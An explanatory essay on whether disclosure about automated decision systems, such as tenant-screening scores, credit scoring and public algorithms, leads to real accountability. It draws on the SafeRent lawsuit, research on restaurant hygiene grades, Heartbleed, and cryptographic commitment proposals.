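# Transparency and the accountability of automated systems: when disclosure helps people and when it does not

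## What do transparency and accountability mean for automated systems?

An automated system is software that makes a decision about people or materially shapes one. It may follow rules written by a programmer or use machine learning to derive patterns from past cases. Landlords use such systems to screen tenants, lenders to grade borrowers, and public bodies to allocate care and benefits. Lawmakers and companies have often responded to concerns about these systems with transparency, which means making information about a system, its use or its results available to outsiders. Giving out such information is called disclosure, and the company or public body that does so is the discloser. People usually hope that disclosure will bring accountability, which means that whoever runs a system has to answer for it. An organisation can be quite transparent without being accountable to anyone, though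 people often use the two words as synonyms.

### A rental application in Massachusetts

In May 2021 Mary Louis, a security guard, learned by email that a "third-party service" had turned down her application for an apartment. The service was SafeRent, which scores rental applicants for landlords on a scale from 200 to 800. Louis had scored 324 and needed 443. According to The Guardian's *She didn’t get an apartment because of an AI-generated score* (2024), SafeRent's 11-page report on her recommended declining her application but did not explain how the company had calculated the score.

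Louis wrote back offering landlord references to show that she had paid her rent on time or early for at least 16 years. The management company replied four minutes later that it did not accept appeals and could not override the screening, but that she was welcome to re-apply when she felt the outcome would be different. Her lawyers quote the exchange in the complaint in *Louis v. SafeRent Solutions* (2022), a class action she brought with another tenant, Monica Douglas.

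Louis already knew more than many people in her position, because someone had notified her that a scoring system was involved and told her which one. She would also have wanted to know which records SafeRent had used and how much each one counted. She held a housing voucher, a public subsidy that paid about 69% of her rent, and her lawyers alleged that the score ignored it. She might have asked who had picked 443 as the cut-off and who could waive it. The hardest thing to find out was whether the score predicted anything useful about tenants with vouchers.

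Her options depended on the answers. If a record was wrong, she could ask the screening company to correct it. According to The Markup's reporting on tenant screening, the company has 30 days to respond, and by then the landlord may have let the apartment to someone else. A voucher holder initially has 120 days to find a home before having to ask for an extension, so the wait could take up a quarter of that time. If the records were accurate but irrelevant, she would instead need contestation, which means challenging the decision as wrong to have it reversed. Or she could seek recourse, which means changing her circumstances to get a better decision next time, perhaps by paying off a credit card. The invitation to re-apply pointed her towards recourse without specifying what to change.

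### An actor and a forum

Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, defines accountability in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament, an audit office or a single superior. The actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct to the forum. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

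Scholars have disputed whether consequences belong in the definition of accountability. Bovens includes them because the possibility of a sanction distinguishes being held to account from volunteering information. He interprets "consequences" broadly. Many ombudsmen obtain redress without the power to fine anyone, and bad publicity can end a career. The forum does not have to punish the actor, as long as the actor knows that consequences are possible.

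In everyday usage, calling an organisation "accountable" is mostly praise. In *Two Concepts of Accountability*, Bovens separates accountability as a virtue, which people admire in officials and organisations, from accountability as a mechanism, an arrangement through which a forum can hold an actor to account. The mechanism is the narrower idea and the more useful one for automated systems, because an outsider can check whether it exists by asking who has to answer, to whom, and what happens if the answer is bad.

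By that standard, transparency provides at most the first part of accountability. Bovens considers openness a very important prerequisite because a forum cannot question conduct it knows nothing about. But publishing information does not oblige any particular body to examine it, and some disclosures do not meet the duty to explain and justify. Louis received a number, a threshold and a recommendation, without justification for any of them. The refusal email referred her to the screening service for questions about the report, but the management company would not hear an appeal.

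Finland's Non-Discrimination Ombudsman took a case to a tribunal after the lender Svea Ekonomi refused a man a loan. AlgorithmWatch's *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination* reports that the tribunal noted he would have got the loan if he had been a woman or a native speaker of Swedish. This is what researchers call a counterfactual explanation, a statement of what would have had to be different for the result to change. The explanation alone would have given the man nothing he could reasonably act on, but the tribunal had the power to act on it. In 2018 it prohibited the practice and backed the order with a conditional fine of €100,000, according to Equinet, the European network of equality bodies.

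Louis eventually found a forum too, in a federal court, where a judge approved a settlement in November 2024, three and a half years after the refusal. Bedayn (2024), in *Renter scoring firm agrees to pay $2.2 million to settle case*, reports that SafeRent admitted no fault but agreed to pay more than $2.2 million and, for five years, to withhold its score in certain cases, including when an applicant uses a voucher. I would not credit the settlement to disclosure alone, since the 11-page report had not persuaded anyone.

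 Still, the refusal email had named SafeRent, and without that name Louis would have had little idea whom to sue.

It was less obvious who should answer for the refusal. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands, in which outsiders struggle to work out who contributed what to an outcome. The management company told Louis that the software had decided. According to SafeRent's report, the management company had set the threshold, and SafeRent's lawyers argued in court that SafeRent only scored applicants and left the decision to landlords. Staff at another property wrote that they did not know why applicants failed and did not need to know. The judge let the discrimination claims against SafeRent proceed anyway, but the parties settled before any court ruled on whether the score discriminated.

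### Three reasons why outsiders cannot see in

Jenna Burrell's *How the machine thinks* (2016) distinguishes three forms of opacity: deliberate secrecy by companies or states, readers' lack of technical knowledge, and the nature of machine learning, including the scale at which people use it. A remedy for one can leave the others in place.

When a company chooses to keep its system secret, the remedy is to force disclosure. Louis's lawyers, for example, alleged that SafeRent kept its weights from applicants, the public and even the landlords who paid for the scores. A legislature can require publication, or a court can order a company to hand over documents. If the company has a real trade secret to protect, an auditor from outside the team that runs the system can examine it in confidence.

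Forcing disclosure does little for people who cannot interpret the information. If SafeRent had published its full formula, Louis would probably have needed a statistician to explain what it meant for her. The remedy is for the discloser to explain the information in plain language, or for an intermediary such as a journalist, researcher, lawyer or campaign group to turn it into something others can use.

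Even experts can find machine learning models hard to understand. *Slave to the Algorithm* (Edwards and Veale, 2017) contrasts machine learning with older rule-based software, in which programmers wrote out the logic that led from inputs to outputs. A learning algorithm instead uses past inputs and outcomes to produce a model whose logic is implicit and rarely easy for people to read. Its developers may be able to see every number in the model and still be unable to give a short, accurate reason for one result. They can choose a simpler model, build a second model that approximates the first, or test how the system treats different groups without trying to read it. An organisation can also decide not to use such a model for decisions it must be able to justify.

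SafeRent's marketing called its product a "rules-based" tool whose factors the company had weighted by statistical significance. If that description was accurate, most of what Louis could not see was probably hidden by ordinary commercial secrecy. Press reports described the product as AI, which suggests a system too complex to explain and could easily lead people to choose the wrong remedy.

### What a disclosure reveals, and to whom

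The most basic disclosure is that a system exists. In November 2025 the Canadian government published a register, or public list, of the automated systems it uses. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) counted 409 entries. Other disclosures cover a system's rules and data. In France, the *Décret n° 2017-330 du 14 mars 2017* sets out how people can request the rules of an algorithm that contributed to an individual decision, though the request counts as refused if the authority does not reply within a month.

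Information about overall performance covers how often a system makes errors and whether it makes more of them for some groups. This information can be the hardest to get. The tenant-screening industry's trade group told The Markup that the errors its reporters had found were not systemic. The reporters could not check this claim because screening companies do not provide their error rates.

An explanation is an account of why a system reached a particular result. Finland's Data Protection Ombudsman ordered Svea Ekonomi to tell a complainant the logic of its automated process, the part that process played in the credit decision and the consequences for the applicant, according to *The Data Protection Ombudsman ordered Svea Ekonomi to correct its practices*, from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators. Edwards and Veale distinguish model-centric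 explanations, which describe the system as a whole, from subject-centric ones, which describe how it behaves around one person's case.

Finally, there are incident reports, such as the OECD's *AI Discrimination Lawsuit Settled for $2.2 Million* (2024), an entry on the SafeRent lawsuit in a public monitor of AI incidents. The entry attributes discrimination directly to the algorithm, although the settlement left that question undecided.

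| What the disclosure reveals | Example | Question it helps to answer | Who can do most with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A system exists | Canada's federal register | Is software involved, and whose? | The public, journalists, researchers |
| Rules and data | French requests for an algorithm's rules | What counts, and how much? | Affected people with expert help, courts |
| Overall performance | Error rates in tenant screening | How often is it wrong, and for whom? | Researchers, regulators, lawyers |
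| One decision | Finnish order to Svea Ekonomi | Why did I get this result? | The affected person |
| An incident | OECD entry on SafeRent | What has gone wrong elsewhere? | Regulators, campaign groups, journalists |

Who receives a disclosure matters because the same facts are more useful to some readers than to others. An affected person, someone about whom a system makes or shapes a decision, knows details that no one else does, such as why an old eviction is misleading. But one applicant cannot see a racial disparity in scores, because it shows up only across many cases. Researchers and lawyers can look for that pattern, and regulators and courts can demand the data and order a change.

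Unlike Louis, Monica Douglas received reasons for her rejection: an unsatisfactory credit history and a record in landlord-tenant court. She replied that her landlord had wanted the apartment for a relative and that she had over 26 years of good history with a previous landlord. When that appeal failed, she drafted a new one with City Life/Vida Urbana, a local housing group, and the management company eventually accepted her. This is the plaintiffs' account of a single case, but it suggests that a good answer to the stated reasons was not enough without an organisation's support.

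An audience is also not necessarily a forum. Bovens doubts that the general public and interest groups always qualify, since they often have no way to judge or sanction the actor. But he also notes that when school inspectors in the Netherlands and the UK put their reports online, local principals increasingly felt obliged to account for themselves in public, although there was little evidence that many parents acted on the reports. An audience that might react can apparently have some effect, at least on people who care what it thinks of them.

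### From sunlight to automated decisions

The belief that publicity disciplines the powerful is much older than automated systems. Brandeis (1913), in *Other People's Money*, repeated the saying that sunlight is the best of disinfectants and argued that American bankers should state their commissions in large type on every advertisement for a security. He expected investors to refuse to buy if they saw an excessive commission, and he thought that merely filing the figures with an official would be almost useless. Twenty years later, Roosevelt (1933), in his *White House Statement on Securities Legislation*, proposed making sellers file truthful information before a sale, on pain of criminal penalties. Freedom of information law applied openness to government, but the US act made little provision for the people described in the records, beyond letting agencies withhold personal data in some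 cases. That observation comes from *Records, Computers and the Rights of Citizens* (1973), a committee report for the US health and welfare department (HEW), in a passage republished by EPIC, a privacy group. The report called for an end to secret record systems and for ways for people to inspect and correct their own records. France went further in its data protection act of January 1978, to which Lanna (2026), in *France*, traces the country's first standards for public algorithms. The text before the Sénat, the upper house of parliament, gave everyone a right to know and contest the information and reasoning used in automated processing whose results are used against them. By 2017 Edwards and Veale saw transparency becoming a prime remedy for unfair algorithms, but they were wary of it because rights to transparency in finance and credit had not necessarily secured just outcomes or effective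 remedies.

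## How is disclosure supposed to lead to accountability?

The argument for compulsory disclosure starts from the fact that a company knows more about its product than outsiders do and usually has reasons to keep the unflattering parts quiet. Journalists and consumer groups can uncover some of this, but they cannot compel anyone to answer them. Fung, Weil and colleagues (2004), in *The Political Economy of Transparency*, point out that only a government can force disclosure or make every discloser report the same facts in the same format, so that people can compare them.

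The strongest part of the argument is that comparison changes incentives. If diners cannot see into restaurant kitchens, keeping a kitchen clean earns a restaurant little extra, so its owner has little reason to spend money on it. Once diners can tell which kitchens are clean, restaurants with dirty ones should lose business. Their owners then have a reason to improve even when no inspector is about to visit, and they can choose the cheapest way to do it. Jin and Leslie set out this reasoning in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003) before testing it on restaurants in Los Angeles.

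Disclosure rules are appealing for automated systems because lawmakers can adopt them without deciding how the systems should work. Lawmakers rarely know in advance, for example, how a tenant-screening score should weigh a housing voucher. They could instead require screening companies to publish how often their scores are wrong, and leave landlords, tenants' groups and rival companies to react.

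The drawback of disclosure is that it gives companies a vague signal. A safety rule specifies what a company must change, and a pollution tax puts a price on each tonne emitted. A company that has to publish information must work out from other people's reactions whether to change anything, and what. If nobody reacts, it has no particular reason to change.

### The action cycle

Fung and colleagues call this chain of reactions the action cycle, and they divide it into six parts:

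1. A law or policy requires disclosure.
2. The discloser produces new information.
3. Users, meaning anyone who might act on the information, notice it and weigh it up.
4. Users act differently as a result.
5. The discloser notices what users are doing and weighs that up.
6. The discloser changes its conduct.

Their favourite example was Los Angeles County, where restaurants began displaying hygiene grades in their windows in 1998. Inspectors mark each restaurant on a 100-point checklist, deducting points for problems such as rodent droppings and poor hand washing, and the score determines whether it gets an A, B or C. A diner sees a C, understands it and eats elsewhere. The owner sees takings fall, connects the fall with the grade, and cleans the kitchen.

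The cycle can break at any of these steps. Since the 1980s, American employers have had to give workers data sheets about hazardous chemicals, but according to the research that Fung and colleagues reviewed, workers understood only about 60% of what was on them. Many of those who did understand could not easily change jobs or working conditions. The later steps can also fail. A cereal company might attribute falling sales to a competitor's advertising when shoppers want less sugar. A carmaker might correctly understand what buyers want and still need three or four years to redesign the car.

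Fung and colleagues concluded that disclosure generally works only when the information fits the existing routines of both users and disclosers. It has to help users get something they already want, reach them when and where they are deciding, and take no more than modest effort to understand. Families choosing a house might care a lot about local schools, for example, but estate agents' offices do not usually display school report cards. Users' reactions then have to affect something the discloser cares about, such as profit or public trust, and reach managers through channels they already watch, in a form they can interpret.

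Disclosure did not lead to accountability for Mary Louis's rental application, because her SafeRent report came too late to help her and the management company gave her no way to reply.

### Changing behaviour and achieving the aim

Even a completed cycle may not achieve what lawmakers wanted. Fung and colleagues therefore say that a disclosure policy has effects if it observably changes what people or organisations do, but is effective only if those changes significantly advance the policy's aim.

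They illustrate this with the nutrition labels that became compulsory on most packaged food in the United States in 1994. Congress wanted to reduce heart disease, cancer and other chronic illnesses, partly by getting people to eat less saturated fat. The label has no effect on a shopper who ignores it and chooses cookies by price and taste. Another shopper might use the label to choose cookies low in calories but high in saturated fat. The label then changes the purchase without reducing the risk that Congress was worried about. Something similar could easily happen with automated systems. A company that has to publish its error rate could lower the figure by narrowing its definition of an error.

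Fung and colleagues rated eight American disclosure policies by this standard. They placed restaurant grades, corporate financial reporting and mortgage-lending data among the highly effective ones. They counted the disclosure of medical errors among the failures, even though the stakes there were much higher. In 1999 the US Institute of Medicine estimated that hospital errors killed between 44,000 and 98,000 Americans a year, and some hospitals were ten times safer than others, so patients had good reason to want this information.

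Several states, including New York and Pennsylvania, published report cards on hospitals and doctors, but few patients knew about them or used them. People mostly kept relying on their doctors, friends and families. Many hospital stays are unplanned, and insurance and distance limit which hospitals patients can choose. The measurements were also contentious, since it can take an expert investigation to tell an error from an unavoidable complication. Hospitals worried about lawsuits had reasons to say as little as possible. There was also some evidence of harm. One analysis associated report cards on heart surgery with more operations on healthier patients, which can improve a surgeon's figures.

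Fung and colleagues thought the problems with hospital report cards might come from their newness and poor design, and that a better scheme could still work. But comparing hospitals with restaurants seemed to support a clear lesson, based largely on the restaurants, that disclosure should be simple and available where people make decisions.

### Did the restaurant grades work?

In November 1997 a local television station in Los Angeles used hidden cameras to show viewers filthy restaurant kitchens. The county voted for grade cards a month later, and they took effect on 16 January 1998.

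Jin and Leslie reported that restaurants' inspection scores rose by about 5% after Los Angeles introduced hygiene grade cards. Customers also began to respond to hygiene. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue did not vary with its score, but afterwards restaurants with an A took in about 5% more than those with a B. Hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20%. Jin and Leslie estimated this fall by comparing Los Angeles with the rest of California, and food-borne illnesses with other digestive disorders, before and after the cards were introduced.

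The hospital result made the study famous. *What Makes Transparency Work?* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007) called it "a clear sign of effectiveness". Even some of the harshest critics of mandated disclosure cited the grades as an exception. Nearly 30 jurisdictions worldwide later adopted restaurant grading. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found that officials or commentators cited the illness finding in 61% of the policy debates it identified.

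Ho and colleagues had believed the finding themselves. While designing a trial of restaurant grades in Seattle, they wanted to know why the Los Angeles effect had been so easy to detect. The original study covered 1995 to 1999. They extended the hospital records to 1983–2009, added reports of laboratory-confirmed illness, and found that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in California's history had struck the south of the state just before the original data began. The main source seems to have been a single large egg ranch. Cases peaked in about 1994 and were already falling when grading began, while northern California had largely escaped the outbreak. Comparing Los Angeles with the whole state would therefore make the outbreak's decline look like an effect of the grade cards.

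This could be badly misleading. Neighboring Orange County had no restaurant grades, yet its reported salmonella rate fell by 41% in 1998, compared with 20% in Los Angeles. Ho and colleagues then ran a placebo test, applying the same statistical method to the other southern counties as if they had introduced grades in 1998. They found an "effect" there that was statistically indistinguishable from the one in Los Angeles.

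They also found a flaw in the statistical model. The design should compare four changes:

(change in food-borne illness in Los Angeles − change in food-borne illness elsewhere) − (change in other digestive illness in Los Angeles − change in other digestive illness elsewhere)

The original model assumed that outside Los Angeles, admissions for food-borne and other illnesses followed the same trend, although food-borne admissions were falling and the others were rising. When Ho and colleagues removed this assumption and used the rest of southern California for comparison, food-borne admissions had fallen by about 17% in both places, so the comparison showed no effect of the grades. When they used the whole of California instead, a smaller relative decline in Los Angeles remained, but it was no longer statistically significant once they included campylobacter, another very common cause of food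 poisoning.

Jin and Leslie (2019) stood by their original conclusion in a reply with the same title, *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*. They wrote that admissions in Los Angeles had fallen relative to the rest of the state, and that the decline was pronounced relative to central and northern California. They accepted that it was insignificant relative to the rest of southern California, but suggested that the grades might also have benefited those neighbouring counties, which would make them a poor comparison group.

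Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, answered that spillovers would also undermine the original study, since it relied on comparing neighbouring areas. They also thought that any benefit should have appeared first in Los Angeles and spread gradually, because the city had more than 20,000 restaurants and inspectors visited each one only once or twice a year. Instead, the model showed equally large drops across southern California within the first quarter of 1998. By their account, Jin and Leslie now agreed that the corrected model was more trustworthy and that media attention and political pressure could have confounded the results.

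Window cards in Los Angeles may have protected diners in San Diego, but the outbreak explains both the timing and the geography without that spillover, so the critics have the better case.

When King County, which includes Seattle, introduced its own restaurant ratings in 2017, Handan-Nader, Ho and Elias randomised the order in which four regions received them (*Feasible Policy Evaluation by Design*, 2020). They found no appreciable effect on illness, hospital admissions or how restaurants handled food. Even the most favourable reading of their data allows only a 7% fall in reported illness and an 11% fall in admissions, well short of 20%. King County's ratings differed from the Los Angeles grades, so the trial cannot show what happened in Los Angeles in 1998, but it makes a large effect there harder to believe.

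Nobody in this exchange challenged the finding that customers responded to the grades, and Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the revenue or inspection results. The rise in inspection scores is now harder to interpret. Jin and Leslie had recognised that inspectors might have become more lenient, and they used the fall in hospital admissions to argue that hygiene had improved. Without that support, leniency could explain the rise. According to the Transparency Policy Project, a research group led by Fung, Graham and Weil, the share of Los Angeles restaurants with an A rose from 58% to 83% by 2003. In King County, inspectors cited fewer of the serious violations that counted towards a rating, while a separate team that issued no ratings found no improvement in the kitchens.

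Restaurant grades, the best-known success of disclosure, have good evidence for the first four steps of the action cycle but much weaker evidence for the last. In Fung and colleagues' terms, the grades had effects, but it is doubtful that they were effective. The action cycle is still a useful list of what has to go right, but simple, well-placed information seems less likely to be enough than the restaurant example suggested.

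### Routes that do not need everyone to act

In the restaurant version of the cycle, ordinary people have to do a lot. Disclosure can also work through a few organisations that have the time and skill to use it.

Since 1975 American banks have had to publish data on their mortgage lending, which now include the race, gender and income of borrowers. Hardly anyone uses these data to choose a bank, but community groups used them to build cases against particular banks and negotiate for more loans in neglected areas. They had leverage because regulators considered lending records when deciding whether to approve a bank's merger. Fung and colleagues judged the policy highly effective, although a good economy and low interest rates also contributed to the growth in lending to minorities, according to the research they cite. Some of that growth came from government-backed loans. The case is better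 evidence that intermediaries can use published data than of how much the data achieved on their own.

Organizations that must disclose information can also improve before anyone reacts to it. After a chemical accident in Bhopal, India, killed more than 2,000 people, Congress created the Toxics Release Inventory in 1986. It requires manufacturers to report each year how many pounds of each toxic chemical every factory releases. Some manufacturers promised drastic cuts nearly a year before the first figures came out. On the day of publication, affected companies lost an average of $4.1 million in stock-market value. Regulators and legislators, who had wanted better data for years, used the figures to press for stricter rules.

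Releases reported to the US Toxics Release Inventory fell by more than half between 1988 and 1999. Residents played little part in the decline, and the data had no apparent effect on house prices. It is unclear how much safer people became, because some companies changed their reporting methods and others switched to chemicals that were not necessarily less toxic. Journalists often treated pounds released as a measure of danger and wrote about the "worst polluters", which gave managers a reason to reduce the weight of their releases but not necessarily the risk. Fung and colleagues rated the inventory only moderately effective.

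This kind of anticipation probably depends on the discloser believing that somebody might react. A chemical company with a national brand and a regulator already interested in it has reason to fear a reaction, but an obscure company that sells tenant scores to landlords may not.

### How small losses add up

For an affected person trying to reverse a decision, the steps multiply. Suppose that a lender's automated system wrongly refuses 1,000 people and sends each of them a notice explaining how to appeal. All the numbers here are invented. Of the 1,000 people, 60% read the notice, and half of those understand it. That leaves 300. Of these, 40% have evidence they could use, such as a bank statement that contradicts the lender's records, which leaves 120. Only 10% of them appeal, perhaps because the others lack the time or doubt it will help. Half of the 12 appeals succeed:

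1,000 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 6

The lender corrects six wrong decisions and leaves 994 in place, even though no single step looks absurd. The table changes one step at a time.

| Change | Decisions put right |
|---|---|
| None | 6 |
| Everyone reads the notice | 10 |
| Every reader understands it | 12 |
| Everyone who understands it has usable evidence | 15 |
| Every appeal succeeds | 12 |
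| Half of those with evidence appeal | 30 |

If a lender redesigned its notice so that everyone read it, it would help four more people. Raising the appeal rate among people with evidence to 50% would help 24 more, but that may require something other than disclosure, such as free advice or a simpler form. Even if every other step worked perfectly, the lender would correct only 100 of the 1,000 decisions if the appeal rate stayed at 10%.

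In practice, the steps are probably less independent than this. People who read a notice only because it was made more prominent might understand less of it than those who would have read it anyway, so the gain could be smaller than 4. But a clearer notice might also encourage more appeals.

The small number of appeals also limits what the lender learns. It receives 12 appeals and upholds its decision in six, so it could conclude that its system rarely goes wrong. It might correct the other six decisions without fixing the fault that caused all 1,000. An intermediary with access to many cases could spot the common fault, and a regulator could order the lender to decide every case again, including those of people who threw the notice away.

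### When people cannot go elsewhere

Unlike a diner, who can go to another restaurant, someone claiming welfare benefits cannot take the claim to another agency, and nobody chooses which police force stops them. People affected by private systems often cannot switch either. SafeRent's customer was the landlord, not Louis, and a landlord might be content with a score that wrongly rejects good tenants as long as plenty of others apply.

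In these settings people cannot take their business elsewhere, so the fourth step of the cycle has to be something else, such as a complaint, an appeal, a lawsuit or a vote. The fifth step changes too. A restaurant notices when customers stop coming because it loses money, but a benefits agency may spend less when claimants give up, so it could mistake the harm for a saving.

Some evidence suggests that disclosure can help even when people cannot choose their provider. Most households cannot choose who supplies their tap water, but since the late 1990s American water systems have had to send customers yearly reports on contaminants and violations. In *The impacts of the "right to know"*, Bennear and Olmstead (2008) studied 517 systems in Massachusetts and found that larger utilities that had to mail the reports directly to customers cut their total violations by 30% to 44%. In *Does Information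 Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States?*, Baker, Bennear and Olmstead (2023) used national data and also found a reduction in health-based violations. However, the Transparency Policy Project notes that federal auditors found serious gaps in the water data that utilities and states generate.

*Targeting Transparency* (Weil, Graham and Fung, 2013) cites the Massachusetts research as an example of agencies acting before the public responds. But disclosure was more likely to work for water utilities, because legal limits on contaminants gave a violation an agreed meaning and almost everyone in town drank the water. When a welfare system wrongly cuts off a small group of claimants, the public may have less sympathy for them, and some voters might even welcome a stricter system. Publicity then puts less pressure on the agency to correct the errors, or encourages it to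 be stricter.

People can also receive information they cannot use. A 1988 law requires large American employers to give workers 60 days' notice before closing a plant. Fung and colleagues classed it as ineffective because the notice did not create other jobs and there were few documented cases of it leading an employer to reverse a closure. A notice that software has cut someone's benefits could be just as useless if the claimant cannot appeal or has no income while waiting for an appeal.

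When people cannot avoid a system, then, disclosure has to lead to a forum that can order a change, as the Finnish tribunal did when it prohibited Svea Ekonomi's lending practice. Fung and colleagues recognised that for some problems, such as mortgage lending, transparency is not enough alone but can work alongside other government action. They also thought that some problems were unsuitable for disclosure altogether. Weil and colleagues give the example of mercury in food, which a government should ban because a label would leave some people exposed to it. A policing system that regularly flags innocent people seems closer to the mercury than to the restaurant kitchen, because the people it flags cannot avoid it even if they understand it well.

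## Why is seeing inside a system not enough?

When people worry about a system they cannot avoid, such as one that flags them to the police, they often demand that its owner publish the code. They are assuming that someone outside will then read it and notice what is wrong. Computer security is a good place to test this assumption because much of the software that protects the internet is already public.

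### A bug in public code

OpenSSL is free software that many websites use to encrypt their traffic. In 2011 a programmer added a feature that lets one computer check that another is still connected, by sending it a short message and asking for the same message back. The sender also states how long the message is, but OpenSSL did not check this number. An attacker could therefore send one word, claim that it was thousands of characters long, and receive the word plus whatever came next in the server's memory, possibly including passwords. The bug, known as Heartbleed, became public in April 2014.

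In *Transparency ≠ Accountability* (Data & Society, 2016), danah boyd pointed out that hundreds of thousands of web servers relied on OpenSSL and that thousands of excellent computer scientists regularly worked with its code. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) reports that the best commercial tools for finding such errors also missed the Heartbleed bug, because its structure differed slightly from what they were designed to find. Many businesses had good reason to want the code checked, but each could easily assume that somebody else was reading it, and OpenSSL received only about $2,000 a year in donations. After Heartbleed, a Linux Foundation project promised to sponsor two full-time developers.

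Publishing the code was still of some use, because the people who found Heartbleed worked at Google and the security company Codenomicon, not for OpenSSL. Code-checking tools have also improved a lot since 2014. But OpenSSL was an easy case in one respect, as boyd also noted, because everyone agreed that a server should not send its memory to strangers. People do disagree about how a tenant score should treat a housing voucher, and a reviewer could read every line of the formula without settling that disagreement.

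### Who is looking?

Kemper and Kolkman (2019), in *Transparent to whom?*, argue that holding an algorithm to account requires a critical audience, meaning people able and willing to question it. One of their examples is the 2050 Calculator, a British government model of energy use and emissions whose full workings were open to anyone. Its developers noticed that very few people looked at the documentation, and felt that people had become less inclined to contest the results, apparently because openness made the model seem trustworthy. This is the developers' impression rather than a measurement, but if they were right, publishing the model reduced scrutiny of it.

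It can be hard to find people competent to assess a system, even inside an organisation. A developer of Pensim2, a British government model for simulating future pensions, could see how the model applied its parameters but had "no idea" how anyone had arrived at them. The US Congressional Budget Office was well placed to review Pensim2 because it ran a similar model. Kemper and Kolkman point out that, for the same reason, it was unlikely to ask whether that kind of model was a good idea.

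David Heald, a scholar of public accounting, distinguishes nominal transparency, which is apparent compliance with disclosure rules, from effective transparency, which requires an audience that can get, understand and use the information. In *The Uses and Abuses of Transparency*, Heald (2022) calls the gap between them a transparency illusion if nominal transparency keeps rising while effective transparency falls.

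His example is the UK's public finances, which score highly in international rankings of openness. For more than 25 years the Treasury said it used public-private partnerships, in which companies finance public projects, because they were better value for money, and denied that it wanted to keep the debts off the government's balance sheet. In 2018 the chief executive of the civil service told a parliamentary committee that this was the key motivation. A government can apparently rank very high for transparency while giving the wrong reason for a major policy. Similarly, a company that posts its code online without any data to run it on increases its nominal transparency but probably achieves little else.

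### People, code and power

Ananny and Crawford (2016), in *Seeing without knowing*, list ten limitations of transparency as an ideal. The most damaging is that disclosure can be disconnected from power. If an organisation does not care what people think and nobody can sanction it, exposure may only make the public more cynical. Their example is data brokers, companies that trade in personal information, which have so far proved more powerful than the people calling for them to be open. Records in that market are often impossible to trace to their source, so someone who finds a false one may still not know whom to ask for a correction. Disclosure also leaves most of the work to individuals, and Edwards and Veale had this burden in mind when they warned of a "transparency fallacy".

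Another strong objection is that an automated system consists of people as well as code. If SafeRent had published its formula, the formula would not have shown Mary Louis the management company's decision to require a score of 443 or its refusal to hear appeals. In her remarks for Data & Society, boyd described software that schedules shop workers. Programmers build it to maximise efficiency for the retailer, and some employees end up working double shifts without sleep. The code may be doing exactly what the retailer wanted, so to find the fault, an outsider has to know what goal the retailer chose and who can change it.

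Access to a system does not guarantee understanding of it. According to Ananny and Crawford, when Google's photo app labelled Black people as gorillas, its engineers could not say precisely where the problem arose, even though they had total access to the system.

They conclude that people should look across systems instead of inside them. This is persuasive about what a code review misses, but it gives an investigator little practical guidance. Someone looking across SafeRent and its customers would still need documents, such as contracts, instructions to staff and records of how often anyone overrode a score. The argument therefore seems to me to support disclosing different things more than it supports disclosing less.

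### Why source code is neither sufficient nor necessary

Kroll and colleagues, a group of computer scientists and lawyers, made a more technical case against relying on source code. A machine learning system derives its rule from data, so a reviewer who has only the code will learn very little about how the system treats applicants. Even an ordinary program can behave differently depending on the time of day or what other software is running on the computer.

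Reviewers can also test the program, but they can rarely try every possible input, and the program might treat an untested case quite differently from a very similar one they tested. Rice's theorem implies that no general procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. Reviewers can still prove properties of particular programs, especially if the designers wrote them with checking in mind.

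The rule an organisation publishes may not be the one it used, and an affected person may have no way to tell. A traveller whom airport staff pull aside for a search could read the selection rule and still wonder whether an official had picked them on a whim. The worry is reasonable, since election officials in many parts of the United States have used updated voting software in place of the version that inspectors had certified, to get new features or bug fixes.

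Kroll and colleagues therefore propose that organisations prove certain facts about their decisions, which they can do while keeping the rule itself secret.

### Committing to a rule in advance

The first tool is a cryptographic commitment, which works like a sealed envelope. An organisation runs a file, such as its decision software, through a calculation that produces a short string of characters and a key. It publishes the string and keeps the key. Nobody can work out the file's contents from the string. If the organisation later hands over the file and the key, anyone can check that they match the string. Finding a different file that also matches is computationally infeasible, so the organisation cannot secretly swap one rule for another.

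The second tool is a zero-knowledge proof, which lets someone prove that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. For example, a sales contractor could prove that she had paid enough tax on her sales without revealing her prices.

Kroll and colleagues apply both tools to the US diversity visa lottery, which grants 50,000 permanent residence visas a year. Some applicants suspect that officials rig it, and winners may face reprisals from people who think the visa was a reward for secretly helping the United States. In the 2012 lottery, programming errors led the State Department to announce incorrect results. But the department cannot publish everything, because many applicants want to keep their applications secret. The software also appeared to draw new random numbers on every run, so nobody could have reproduced the result even with full disclosure.

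Their redesigned lottery would work like this:

1. Long before the draw, the department publishes a commitment to its software.
2. It publishes a commitment to the full set of applications.
3. It obtains a starting number, called a seed, by a method it cannot control, such as a public draw. The software calculates all its "random" choices from the seed, so the same software, applications and seed always give the same winners. Otherwise the department could rerun the lottery until its favourites won.
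4. It runs the software and announces the winners, along with a zero-knowledge proof that the committed software and applications produce exactly this result.
5. If somebody challenges the result, a court can order the department to hand over the files and keys, and can check them against the commitments.

Some decisions, such as whether to audit a taxpayer, have to stay private as well. The organisation then publishes three commitments: A to the rule, B to the person's data and C to the decision. The proof shows that

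(rule in A) applied to (data in B) = (decision in C)

without revealing any of the three. If A is the same string for every taxpayer, they can all see that the authority used one rule for everyone.

### What the proof leaves open

With this method, SafeRent could have proved to Louis that its usual formula, applied to the records it held about her, gave a score of 324. That would have ruled out favouritism, which was not her complaint. SafeRent could have given the same kind of proof whether or not the formula counted her voucher. Kroll and colleagues say that applying a rule consistently does not make it a good rule. The proof would not show that the records were accurate either. In the visa lottery, for example, officials could add invented applicants and give a winning place to a friend, and the designers would need further techniques from secure voting to prevent this.

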